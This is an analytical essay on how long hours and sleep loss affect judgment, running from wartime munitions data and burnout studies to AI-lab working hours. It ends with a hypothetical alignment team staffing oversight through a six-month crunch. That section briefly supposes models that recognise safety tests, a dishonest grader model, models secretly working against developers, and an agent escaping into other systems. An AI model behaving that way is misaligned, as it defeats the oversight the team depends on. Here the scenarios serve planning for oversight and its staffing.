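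Pencavel also writes that 48 hours spread over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours spread over seven, but his own estimates don't support this. Taking the first curve, which ignores Sundays, and subtracting the loss from Sunday work gives the 1.4 percent advantage he reports. But the longest weeks tended to include Sundays, so that curve already contains part of the loss, and the calculation counts that part twice. The equation that includes Sunday work from the start gives the 70-hour week roughly 10 percent more output than the 48-hour week.

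That is still a poor return on 46 percent more hours. The same equation predicts that 56 hours over six days would produce about 4 percent more output than 70 hours over seven. To get the most output from these workers, a manager would have ended Sunday work before making any other cut.

In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel hypothesized that a long week harms later work because it leaves people more tired and gives them less time to recover before the next week starts. If he is right, a single 65-hour week does less harm than the fifth in a row.

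### From fuzes to decisions

Like a crisis team, the munitions workers believed that their work was urgent. Pencavel suspects that people in a national emergency may suppress fatigue that would show in peacetime, but the slowdown still appeared among these workers.

The figures of 49 and 63 hours do not carry over to intellectual work. Pencavel expects the threshold to vary even between manual jobs. When a machinist tires, the loss is limited to the fuzes she doesn't make. A manager who approves a bad plan in his 65th hour can undo the whole week's work, so extra hours could start to do more harm than good earlier for him. The machinist's work also ends when she leaves the factory, while a manager may still be going over a decision at dinner. But he may be the only one who knows why the team rejected an option on Tuesday, which makes another hour of his time more valuable than another hour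 at a lathe. He can also save routine tasks for when he is tired.

This evidence still gives reason to doubt that a 70-hour week yields 70 hours' worth of work, and reason to protect a full day off. Modern data on desk work would be better, but they seldom cover such long weeks. A study of 332 agents in a Dutch call center, which soon.works also describes, had more than 33,000 days of records, but the agents worked less than 18 hours a week on average.

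Accident rates reflect errors more closely than output does. Pencavel cites a study of more than 10,000 American workers between 1987 and 2000. After the researchers adjusted for several other differences, those who worked at least 60 hours a week had a 23 percent higher injury rate than others, and those who worked at least 12 hours a day had a 37 percent higher rate. These findings are evidence that long hours make people less careful or slower to react, although the jobs that demand them may also be more dangerous in ways the researchers could not fully measure.

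### The Whitehall II study

The best-known study of long hours and thinking in office workers is *Long working hours and cognitive function* (Virtanen et al., 2009). It used data on 2,214 British civil servants with full-time jobs from the larger Whitehall II project. The participants took five mental tests between 1997 and 1999 and again about five years later. The tests covered short-term memory, reasoning, vocabulary and two kinds of verbal fluency, which is how quickly a person can produce words that fit a rule.

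The civil servants were about 52 years old on average at the start. According to HCPLive, a news site for doctors, 853 of them worked 35 to 40 hours a week, 1,180 worked 41 to 55, and 181 worked more than 55.

People who worked more than 55 hours a week had lower vocabulary scores than those who worked 40 or less, both at the start and five years later. Their reasoning scores also declined more over the five years. The other three tests showed no difference. The gaps ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 points, which the researchers compared to the effect of smoking, a risk factor for dementia. CBS News repeated the comparison in *Too Much Overtime Takes Mental Toll*. The comparison makes the result sound more dramatic than it is, because a difference of about one point could matter for the health of a large population but be too small to notice in any one person's decisions.

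The people who worked the longest hours were also more likely to be married men with more education, higher rank and higher incomes, according to MercatorNet, an opinion site. They slept less, drank more and felt more distressed, but had more social support. Virtanen's team adjusted for most of these factors, including sleep disturbances, and the differences remained. That is some evidence that long hours do harm apart from lost sleep.

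The vocabulary result is still weak evidence of harm. Tiredness is unlikely to make people forget what words mean, and the gap was already there at the first test. Officials who find the work harder than colleagues of the same rank and education may stay later to finish it, so lower ability would lead to longer hours rather than the reverse. The decline in reasoning is harder to explain this way, because it was measured against people's own earlier scores. But it was one result among several, in a group of only 181, and it concerns changes over five years. It can't show whether six months of long weeks would have any effect, or whether the effect would go away afterwards.

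*The effects of work on cognitive functions*, a systematic review from 2024, includes only three studies of prolonged hours. One tested 2,337 workers in southern France and found that those who had worked before six in the morning or after ten at night the previous day did worse on mental tests. Such hours also cut into sleep, so the study can't separate the effect of the working hours from that of lost sleep. *Impact of Shift Work and Long Working Hours on Worker Cognitive Functions*, a review from 2021, describes the same difficulty. Where workload and tiredness were similar across schedules, disturbance of the body clock seemed to explain the decline better than fatigue did.

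### A full day of hard mental work

Experiments can change the work while holding sleep constant. In 2016, Mathias Pessiglione's group in Paris did this with volunteers who spent a day on either hard or easy versions of the same mental tasks. Only those who did the hard versions became more likely to choose a small immediate reward over a larger later one. They also showed less activity in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people override habits and impulses.

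Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues repeated the design with more kinds of choice (*A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control*, 2022). Forty volunteers worked for six and a quarter hours on two tasks in which a new letter appeared every 1.6 seconds. In one task, the color of each letter told them whether to judge it as vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case. The rule changed 12 times in 24 letters for the 24 people in the hard group, and only once for the 16 in the easy group. In the other task, the hard group said whether each letter matched the one three places back, and the easy group whether it matched the one before it.

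After every 24 letters, the volunteers made four choices between 50 euros with a drawback and a smaller sum with little or no drawback. The drawback could be a wait, half an hour of difficult mental work, half an hour of hard cycling, or a risk of getting nothing. The researchers set the smaller sums so that each person would choose them about half the time at the start of the day.

By the end of the day, the hard group had shifted toward rewards that came sooner or took less effort, while the easy group had not. Neither group became more or less willing to take risks.

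None of this showed in the volunteers' performance. Both groups stayed above 80 percent accuracy all day, and the hard group's accuracy fell no faster than the easy group's. Both groups reported the same increase in tiredness. If these results extend from choices about 50 euros to decisions at work, a manager at the end of a hard day could work as accurately as she did in the morning and feel no more tired than a colleague who had an easy day, yet be readier to choose a quick fix over a thorough one.

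The researchers also found more glutamate, a chemical that brain cells use for signaling, in the lateral prefrontal cortex of the hard group. They suggest that its build-up makes further effort harder. This explanation is less certain than the change in behavior, because the scanner could not distinguish glutamate inside cells from glutamate outside them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Financial Impulsivity Increases as the Workday Wears On* reports that the 2016 experiment's researchers had also called for more work on the biology.

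Readers have good reason to be wary of such results. An older theory, ego depletion, held that self-control draws on a limited supply, perhaps of blood sugar, which even a short effort can use up. Many small experiments seemed to confirm it. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues coordinated the same test in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Wiehler and colleagues accept that the older theory still lacks support.

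The failed replication does not refute the Paris results, because it tested the effects of a few minutes of effort, while the Paris group tested most of a day. The easy group is also a better control than many fatigue studies have, since it spent just as long on equally dull tasks. But the same researchers ran both Paris experiments, and the statistical evidence for the key result in the second, which had 40 people, was only moderately strong (p = 0.02). Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, compared people who did 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work with others who watched relaxing videos. They concluded that fatigue makes preferences less stable, which is different from a steady shift toward the easy option.

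None of these experiments followed people into a second day, so they do not show whether the effect builds up over weeks. The nearest evidence comes from the Paris group's study of endurance athletes with a mild form of burnout from too much training. The athletes showed the same shift toward immediate rewards and the same change in brain activity, but their overload was physical.

### Burnout and test scores

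People with burnout often say that they can't concentrate or remember things, but tests confirm this less often than one might expect. *Cognitive functioning, sleep quality, and work performance in non-clinical burnout* cites a 2014 review that found only 15 usable studies from 2005 to 2013. The reviewers concluded that people with burnout tend to do worse on tests of attention, memory and executive functions, the abilities used to plan, switch between tasks and hold back a habitual response.

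The clearest deficits appear in people ill enough to be patients. *Objective cognitive functioning in patients with stress-related disorders* compares the test scores of patients with adjustment disorder or exhaustion disorder, both brought on by stress, with the scores expected of healthy people. The patients did slightly to moderately worse in every area, and worst at recalling a list of words and holding back an automatic response.

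Yet the severity of the patients' burnout symptoms was related to only one of seven test scores, verbal fluency, and accounted for less than 4 percent of the differences between patients on that test (a correlation of −0.19). Asking people how burned out they feel is therefore a poor way to find out whose thinking has suffered.

Among people who are still at work, studies of burnout and cognitive performance conflict. *Burnout and Cognitive Performance* describes one study in which burned-out people were slightly slower on a perceptual test but otherwise did no worse than healthy employees, and another that found no link between burnout and performance in psychiatric nurses. In a third, employees with more burnout had better working memory and higher general intelligence. *Job burnout, cognitive functioning, and Brain-derived neurotrophic factor expression* reports that Mexican nurses with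 burnout scored higher on reasoning, memory and attention than those without it.

Burnout probably doesn't improve thinking. Ambitious and capable people may take on more work and so burn out more often, which would hide a real decline when they are compared with their colleagues. Such comparisons could also exaggerate a decline. *Cognitive functioning in non-clinical burnout* points out that employees who are worse at planning and staying focused may struggle more with their jobs and burn out as a result. Only studies that test the same people before and after they burn out can settle which effect is larger.

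Employees who still come to work matter more to a crisis team than patients do, but the evidence about them is the weakest. Their complaints deserve attention as a sign that they may become ill, but are not a reliable measure of errors. *Cognitive Impairments in Occupational Burnout* describes a study in which people under long-term stress rated their own memory and thinking as worse, but scored no differently from other people on tests of memory, word fluency and copying patterns with blocks.

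### Officials in the COVID-19 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was a crisis in which all these conditions could occur together in governments. In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry announced that the response of the country's four governments was often "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). According to Dunton's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the Inquiry acknowledged that politicians and officials faced "extreme pressure", and said that their failure to act sooner could have cost more than 20,000 lives.

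Together, these two findings do not establish that exhaustion led to fatal mistakes. Pressure is not a measure of fatigue, and the inquiry's verdict on the governments' decisions does not show what the same people would have decided after a month of normal working weeks. The first national lockdown came in March 2020, when the crisis was only weeks old, so months of overwork cannot explain the delay before it, though they could have affected decisions later that year.

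The inquiry also describes a cause unrelated to sleep or hours. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports its criticism of Prime Minister Boris Johnson for failing to restrain his adviser Dominic Cummings, and of a "toxic and chaotic culture" that harmed decisions. Long hours could have made the culture worse, since tired people may be more irritable. But rested people can also bully their colleagues, who will then be slower to report bad news.

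Testimony can establish how long people worked, whether anyone could replace them and how they felt, but it is much weaker evidence of how many mistakes the overwork caused. A witness who regrets a decision has a reason to remember being exhausted, as the captain of flight 808 did. Exhaustion is also common in ordinary times. Pencavel cites a survey of almost 30,000 American workers between 2001 and 2003, in which nearly 38 percent reported low energy, poor sleep or fatigue in the previous two weeks.

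Even a direct count of hospital errors during the pandemic would be hard to interpret. Staff were treating a new disease, often with more patients and on unfamiliar wards, and any of these could lead to more mistakes even among rested staff. A fair test would compare staff who did the same work at the same time but had different amounts of rest, as the trials with American interns and residents tried to do.

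## Working hours and strain at AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026

As with officials in the pandemic, most of the evidence about people at AI laboratories is testimony. It comes from interviews with journalists and from posts by former staff, and covers hours and stress much better than sleep or mistakes.

### Eighty to a hundred hours a week

On October 22, 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Several compared their situation to war, according to the article, which Mint carried as *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (2025). Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, told the Journal that they were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years".

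Many workers at AI laboratories said the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends. But according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, they also said repeatedly that they worked long hours by choice. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said she worked on ideas in her free time because she didn't want to leave good ones unexplored.

Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) notes that such hours seem confined to a small group of highly paid experts whom every company wants, so the headline number does not describe the average employee. The article also cites company card data from the payments firm Ramp, which showed more weekend takeout orders in San Francisco in 2025. Card records avoid the exaggeration possible in self-reports, but these cover the whole city and don't show who ate the meals or where they worked.

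### Pushes of more than 90 hours

The BBC published another account on August 10, 2026, after speaking to current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026), some OpenAI and Anthropic employees said major development pushes could last for weeks and require more than 90 hours of work a week.

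The Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* summarizes the BBC's report a little differently. It reports that some pushes lasted several weeks and that some employees worked more than 90 hours in a seven-day period. Both could be true without anyone having worked 90 hours a week for several weeks in a row, and the difference matters a great deal for fatigue.

A former technical employee of OpenAI reported working at least 70 hours most weeks there, and now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, except during pushes. For comparison, American rules limit airline crews to 60 hours of flight duty a week, while federal law does not limit weekly working hours for adults in general.

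Meta employees told the BBC that the company "drafted" people onto AI teams, and that anyone who refused had to quit. They described late nights, weekend work and a feeling of always being on call.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Meta and Google declined to comment, so nobody has publicly confirmed or corrected these hours. Some of the workers had already left their jobs and may remember the worst weeks most clearly. But the researchers in the Journal's report, who were mostly still in their jobs and enthusiastic about them, described hours at least as long.

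### How much sleep such weeks leave

Someone who works 100 hours a week, spread evenly over seven days, has 9.7 hours a day for everything else. At 90 hours a week, it is 11.1. Either schedule would in principle allow seven hours of sleep, though at 100 hours that would leave less than three hours a day for meals, travel and family.

People who work this much usually sleep less than their schedules allow. The Boston interns slept 6.6 hours a day when they worked 85 hours a week, and Navy sailors slept 5.4 when they worked about 90. AI researchers may sleep more, because few of them work fixed night shifts, or less, because they can take work home. Five to seven hours a day is only a guess, though a reasonable one.

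Engineer Calvin French-Owen was part of a 17-person team that built OpenAI's coding tool Codex in seven weeks, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI*. He wrote that he was up until 11 or midnight most nights, his newborn woke him at 5:30 every morning, and he headed back to the office at seven. Gizmodo's *An Engineer’s Diary Reveals the Human Cost* quotes him as saying that this was probably the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade.

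He therefore had at most 5.5 to 6.5 hours for sleep on those nights. Under the formula from the 14-night laboratory experiment, he would have built up 23 to 37 excess hours awake in two weeks, compared with about 24 for one night without sleep. The formula can't show how he was doing in the seventh week, and his limit may have been above or below the average. He also lost some of that sleep because of his baby.

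French-Owen did not report that the team's judgment suffered, and Codex was a success. He wrote in his blog post *Reflections on OpenAI* that there was no personal drama behind his departure. His account is good evidence that an able team can meet a hard deadline on short sleep. But the team had a clear goal throughout, and the laboratory results on sleep loss give more reason to worry about people whose plan stops working halfway through.

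Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, told the BBC that failures in the company's internal systems often forced engineers to work through the night, and that his sleep and health had improved since he left. This is one person's account, and other changes that came with leaving the job may also have improved his health.

None of these journalists measured anyone's sleep. No AI developer seems to have published data on how much its employees sleep or how many mistakes they make because of fatigue. A company could hold such data privately, but until someone publishes it, any figure for impairment at an AI laboratory has to be extrapolated from studies of doctors, sailors and laboratory volunteers.

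### What the companies have done about hours

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI gave its whole staff a week off. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI’s Weeklong Shutdown Signals Strain in AI Talent Wars*, which cites a report by WIRED, describes this as a break after several months of 80-hour weeks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* argues that it was instead a defense against Meta, which was offering OpenAI's researchers very large sums to leave.

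The motive for the week off made little difference to how rested people were afterwards. A week off helps, but seven days of recovery did not fully restore laboratory volunteers. The benefit would probably fade if the 80-hour weeks resumed.

Some executives have also encouraged staff to work more. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" (Nolan, 2025, *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed '996' work model*). TechSpot reports that Meta's chief technology officer wanted employees to use the time AI saved them to do more work, and called a request for extra days off "very dumb". In 2026, OpenAI encouraged other companies to experiment with a four-day week, but the former employee who spoke to the BBC said OpenAI had not tried one while they were there.

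### Stress and burnout

People who test AI models for dangers report strain too. On September 22, 2026, the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had gone on sick leave because of stress. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of the report, attributes burnout and low morale partly to tight schedules for testing unreleased models and fears about how quickly the technology was spreading and improving. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary, says four people told the Financial Times that the testing deadlines affected staff.

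*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, is the most relevant report for alignment work because it covers AISI, whose staff work under time pressure to find dangerous behavior in models. It reports that AISI has roughly 100 employees. The institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the model was announced in April 2026, though it may have had access earlier and so could have spent longer than six days on testing. In a group that small, even a few absences may leave colleagues with noticeably more work. The security incidents and training pauses of July to September 2026 probably added to the load at the AI laboratories.

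The summaries do not include the number of people on leave or a comparison with other government offices. Kommersant adds that rushed schedules make the testing worse. That is plausible, but it appears to be the newspaper's own comment, and the newspaper gives no count of dangers the institute missed.

Hieu Pham left OpenAI after more than seven months, having previously worked at Google DeepMind and xAI. When he left, he posted that he was burnt out and that "the intensive work came with a price", according to Hindustan Times' *‘I am burnt out’*. He called the decline in his mental health "real, miserable, scary, and dangerous", and admitted that he used to scoff at such things. He planned to take his family to Vietnam and look for a way to recover.

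Pham blamed intensive work, but he did not mention sleep or say that he had made more mistakes. People with burnout often complain of trouble thinking that tests don't detect, so his post can't establish that his judgment had suffered. It does suggest that someone may not take the risk seriously until they become ill.

Many other public statements from AI researchers concern the technology more than the working conditions. While still at OpenAI, Pham also wrote that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quotes his post and reports that another OpenAI researcher had left over ethical concerns. A former AISI employee told the Financial Times that experts in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried by the latest jump in AI capabilities, including the ability to design viruses unlike any in nature.

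An employee who loves the work can sleep five hours a night while a colleague who is frightened by it sleeps eight. A manager or journalist may notice the frightened employee first, even if the other is making more mistakes. Worry can keep people awake, but the reports don't show how often this happened.

Many researchers choose their hours, but people who have been short of sleep for weeks are poor judges of their own fatigue, so their willingness to continue is weak evidence that they are fit to work. Choice may still reduce the harm, because people who tolerate short sleep badly are more likely to have left such jobs or never taken them.

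### AI tools and the length of the day

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found that AI tools, which could in principle save workers time, instead intensified work at an American technology company with about 200 employees. From April to December 2025, they observed its staff in person two days a week, followed its internal messages and conducted more than 40 long interviews. Harvard Business Review published their article in February 2026, and the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted it as *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

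The company did not require anyone to use AI, but those who did took on more work. Product managers and designers began to write code, which engineers then had to check and finish. People also switched between several AI tasks running at once. They sent prompts during lunch, in meetings and just before leaving their desks, and some realized only later that their breaks no longer felt like rest. The artillery teams that fell behind had probably lost their breaks in the same way.

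Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, recognized the effect in his own work. In a post about the article, he wrote that after an hour or two on parallel projects, his mental energy for the day felt almost gone. He also knew people who were losing sleep because they couldn't resist sending one more prompt.

The Berkeley researchers warn that such overwork can impair judgment and cause errors, but they did not measure either. Their claim that AI tools "consistently" intensify work also goes further than their evidence, because they studied a single company without a comparison group, and that company might have become busier without the tools.

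### More code than people can review

If AI writes more of the code, people have more to check. Anthropic says its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to TweakTown. The company measured this itself, and more code isn't necessarily more useful code, but someone still has to review it or decide to skip the review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a mid-sized software company, which was not an AI laboratory. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally checks before it becomes part of the product. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

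The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. AI tools reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent.

Applying those percentages to the growth in volume shows what they mean in practice. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were roughly:

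| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With a human reviewer's comment | 39 | 65 |
| With human approval but no comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers did more work, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss undiscovered defects. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests overall, though the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

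The developers also didn't work much longer. They were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. Most of the strain on review at this company came from the volume of work, so reviewers could have been overloaded even if they slept well.

### Why rare faults depend on attention

If one change in 500 hides a serious fault, an engineer who reviews 20 changes a day will meet one about every 25 working days. Sleepy people miss even the frequent, obvious signals of the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), and a fault in code is harder to spot because it looks much like the sound code around it. If the engineer's attention lapses for ten seconds as she reads past the fault, she may not find out for months, so she has almost no way of noticing that her reviews have got worse.

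A reviewer has to understand what the code is meant to do as well as pay attention. Unlike someone taking the attention test, she can protect her accuracy by slowing down and reading a passage twice, much as the artillery teams did on urgent requests. But if her load has doubled, she has less time to do this, and the quickest way through the queue is to approve changes without comment.

This argument is an inference from other kinds of work, because He and colleagues did not test the reviewers' attention. In the ROSTERS trial, residents' lapses in attention were only weakly linked to their serious errors. Tiredness could matter less for code review than the number of changes does.

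Automated review may help, since software doesn't get tired. OpenAI says that Codex reviews every pull request inside the company. But if Codex catches most ordinary mistakes, those left for human reviewers will be rarer and stranger, and a reviewer who has seen it approve hundreds of sound changes may read the next one less carefully.

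## A small alignment team in a six-month crunch period

An alignment team could have as much AI-written work to review as those code reviewers, and it would also have to judge whether the systems that wrote it were safe to develop further. Some people in AI safety expect both demands to peak at once. Much alignment work is hard to do before the relevant systems exist, so a lot of it may fall in the last months or years before AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. A crunch period is a stretch of months like this, when AI progresses rapidly and people have to make alignment decisions they had put off.

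In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, an essay about AI risk, Anna Salamon argues that the right response depends on how long the emergency lasts. Someone with five hours to deal with a problem may be right to skip sleep, but someone with a year will probably get more done by sleeping as usual tonight. A six-month crunch is much closer to the year, so the team will probably get more done if it resists the temptation to put normal life on hold.

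Her other principle is that it matters how well people know the remedy. If you will lose your home unless you pay the mortgage, you know what to do, and it can make sense to work long hours at a job that leaves you too tired to think. If you don't know what will help, it makes more sense to protect your general abilities, because you will probably need them. Salamon thinks AI risk is mostly a problem of this second kind. She describes her essay as partly "hard-to-justify personal opinions", and it contains no data on sleep. But the laboratory evidence fits this principle, because sleep-deprived people did especially badly when a plan that had worked stopped working.

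### Twelve people and 26 weeks

Suppose an AI developer has an alignment team of 12, and for 26 weeks its models improve so fast that the team faces a new decision every week or two. The team is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, but its size is realistic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, an independent group that tests AI models, is putting a team of six inside OpenAI for four months.

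A 26-week crunch is 13 times as long as the longest laboratory experiment on short nights described earlier, and more than six times as long as the medical residents' stints in intensive care, so any estimate of how tired the team would be in its fifth month is an extrapolation.

The team has many jobs, but four of them show how unevenly the evidence applies.

In week 5, a model passes a safety test that earlier models often failed. It may have become safer, or it may have behaved well because it recognized the test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set levels at which they stop. Someone still has to notice that a result looks too good. Attention tests are only a rough guide to who will notice, because spotting an odd result also requires knowing what a normal one looks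 like. In the game with two islands, a week of five-hour nights made people almost fully convinced by a single success. If that carries over to test scores, a team short of sleep might believe good results too quickly. This is a guess from one small experiment.

The second job is checking research that AI systems have written. A tired reviewer might still follow a paper's argument well enough, since sleepless players of the business game maintained their critical reasoning scores. She is more likely to slip in dull work such as checking a table against its data. After a day of hard mental work, she may also settle for a quicker check, if the Paris results on effort apply. Nobody seems to have tested tired people on this task, and the code review study suggests that volume could matter more than fatigue. If AI systems produce 40 reports a week and a careful check takes three hours, checking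 takes 120 hours a week, or almost three people working 42 hours each. If the number of reports doubles twice, checking takes 480 hours, nearly all the time that the team's 12 people have. Working 84 hours a week instead would make room for only one more doubling.

Then the team has to advise on whether a training run may continue. The evidence doesn't settle whether tiredness would make them more or less cautious. In Zurich, people took more risks after a week of short nights, but tired airline crews chose safer options in a simulator. The final decision would probably belong to senior leaders, who may be as tired as the team. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that October 2026 guidance from three US government agencies advises developers to start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

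Finally, the team sometimes has to reverse an earlier approval. Suppose that in week 6 it let the developer use a model to grade other models' work during training, and in week 14, after eight weeks of training that depended on the grader, it finds signs that the grader is dishonest. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's proposals, OpenAI wants developers to be able to find everything a misaligned model was used for, including grading and producing data, so that they can undo its effects. This makes a reversal possible, but someone must still decide to make it. The experiments on changed rules test nearly the ability that this decision requires, but most of them kept people awake for at least a whole night, and the evidence from weeks of short nights is weaker. Rested people also dislike undoing eight weeks of work, so a team that refuses to reverse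 itself is not necessarily tired.

### Covering the nights

Training runs continue overnight, so the developer may want someone from the team at work at all times. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes four people working 42 hours each, or two working 84. With only two, each would work a 12-hour shift every day for six months, one of them always at night.

Twelve people each working 42 hours a week provide 504 hours, exactly enough to staff three such posts. The table shows how much time each person would have left for research, checking and other work.

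| Posts covered at all hours | Hours left per person in a 42-hour week | Hours left per person in a 60-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 60 |
| One | 28 | 46 |
| Two | 14 | 32 |
| Three | 0 | 18 |

With three posts, the team could watch the models but not study them, unless people worked far more than 42 hours a week. These figures are optimistic because they leave out illness and vacations. If everyone took two of the 26 weeks off, three posts would require 45.5 hours a week from each person at work.

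Each post has 14 handoffs a week with 12-hour shifts and 21 with eight-hour shifts. Over 26 weeks, that is 364 or 546 chances to leave out something important. If the outgoing and incoming person overlap for half an hour, each post needs an extra 7 or 10.5 staff hours a week. Twelve-hour shifts save some of that time, but they put more work into the hours when people are most tired. A developer with offices on different continents could avoid much of the night work by passing a post between daytime teams, but each site would need enough people who understand the run.

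A less demanding arrangement is to let people sleep at home and wake them if something happens. With one person on call each night, each of the 12 covers about 15 nights in 26 weeks. If only four know the run well enough, each covers about 45.

How well they sleep then depends on the number of alerts. If automated monitors raise 100 alerts a week, spread evenly through the day and night, about five would arrive during each night's eight hours of sleep, which would be much like working a night shift for the person on call. With three alerts a week, the whole team would have about one broken night a week. Reducing false alarms therefore also protects sleep.

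OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company's system pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

This is a good rule for tired people. Someone who wakes at three in the morning may need much of that half hour to become fully alert, and the pilots in NASA's nap study had 20 minutes to do so. OpenAI's rule doesn't require her to solve the problem, because doubt is enough reason to pause. She can still dismiss a real alarm, particularly if the last ten were false and she wants to go back to bed.

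The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, with a set of early guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. The Indian Express reports that the proposals include an on-call person who receives urgent alerts, and IT之家 reports that a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged such an alert in time. On-call duty implies some kind of schedule, but neither outlet reports a proposed rota, a minimum number of people to share the duty, or rest after a disturbed night.

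For a small team, the automatic pause could be more useful than a rota. A run that stops at two in the morning and waits until eight for a rested person loses six hours, so one such pause a week would lose less than 4 percent of the run's time. The idle computers may be expensive, but staffing the nights takes a large part of a 12-person team. A pause will not help much if an AI agent has already escaped into other systems, so someone would still have to be reachable for the worst cases.

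### The argument for long hours

The argument for working much longer hours is that the next 26 weeks may decide whether powerful AI turns out well, and only these 12 people understand the systems well enough to do the work. Nobody can train replacements in time, and each extra hour the team works adds something useful. On this view, they should work as many hours as they can bear and catch up on sleep afterwards.

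These months could be decisive, but the team would have trouble knowing it at the time. Salamon wrote that she would not be too surprised if the most dangerous period were a couple of years away, or more than thirty. A team that exhausts itself at the first sign of rapid progress may have little energy left when the real crunch begins. One reader of her essay admitted to finding emergencies attractive because in a fire every move is forced and nobody has to weigh difficult choices. This attraction is a reason to have someone outside the team confirm that the crunch period has begun and to set a date for reviewing the decision.

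If the six months are decisive, an extra hour of good work is more valuable, but errors such as a bad approval also do more harm. So the high stakes alone don't determine how long anyone should work.

The deadline may also be movable. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. Anthropic decided to delay the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch. Six more weeks would give 12 people on a 42-hour week about 3,000 extra hours. Without the delay, each of them would have to work nearly 52 hours a week for all 26 weeks to gain as many. The delay would help less if the rest of the company used it to produce more work for the team to check.

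The second premise, that nobody can replace the experts, is partly true. Someone who has followed a model since its first tests knows things that a new colleague would take weeks to learn, and any handoff would lose some of that knowledge. But outsiders can take over part of the work. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether the safeguards would detect it. If Apollo's six people worked 42 hours a week for 17 weeks, they would provide almost 4,300 hours, about a third of what the invented team has in 26 weeks. OpenAI's researchers have to spend some of their own time explaining things to them.

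A team that works long hours risks losing an expert it can't replace, but that risk doesn't clearly justify shorter hours. An expert who works 60 hours a week for 26 weeks provides 1,560 hours, compared with 1,092 at 42 hours a week. If she works the longer week but falls ill after 15 weeks and doesn't return, she provides 900. The chance of such an illness would have to exceed about 70 percent before the longer week yielded fewer hours on average. Burnout also matters for her own sake and for whatever the team has to do in week 27, but a manager who thinks only of total hours could reasonably accept the risk.

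The case against long hours therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that the extra hours add useful work. If alignment work followed the curve from the British munitions factories, 12 people working 70 hours a week would produce about as much as 13 people working 49. Their 252 extra hours a week would add only as much output as about 62 hours at the 49-hour rate. The real number for alignment work could be much higher for someone absorbed in a good idea, or much lower for someone reading her 30th report of the week.

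Errors could cancel out a gain of this size. If the team wrongly approved a grading model and correcting the mistake took 500 hours, that would cancel eight weeks of extra output from all 12 people. Nobody knows how much 70-hour weeks would raise the chance of such a mistake.

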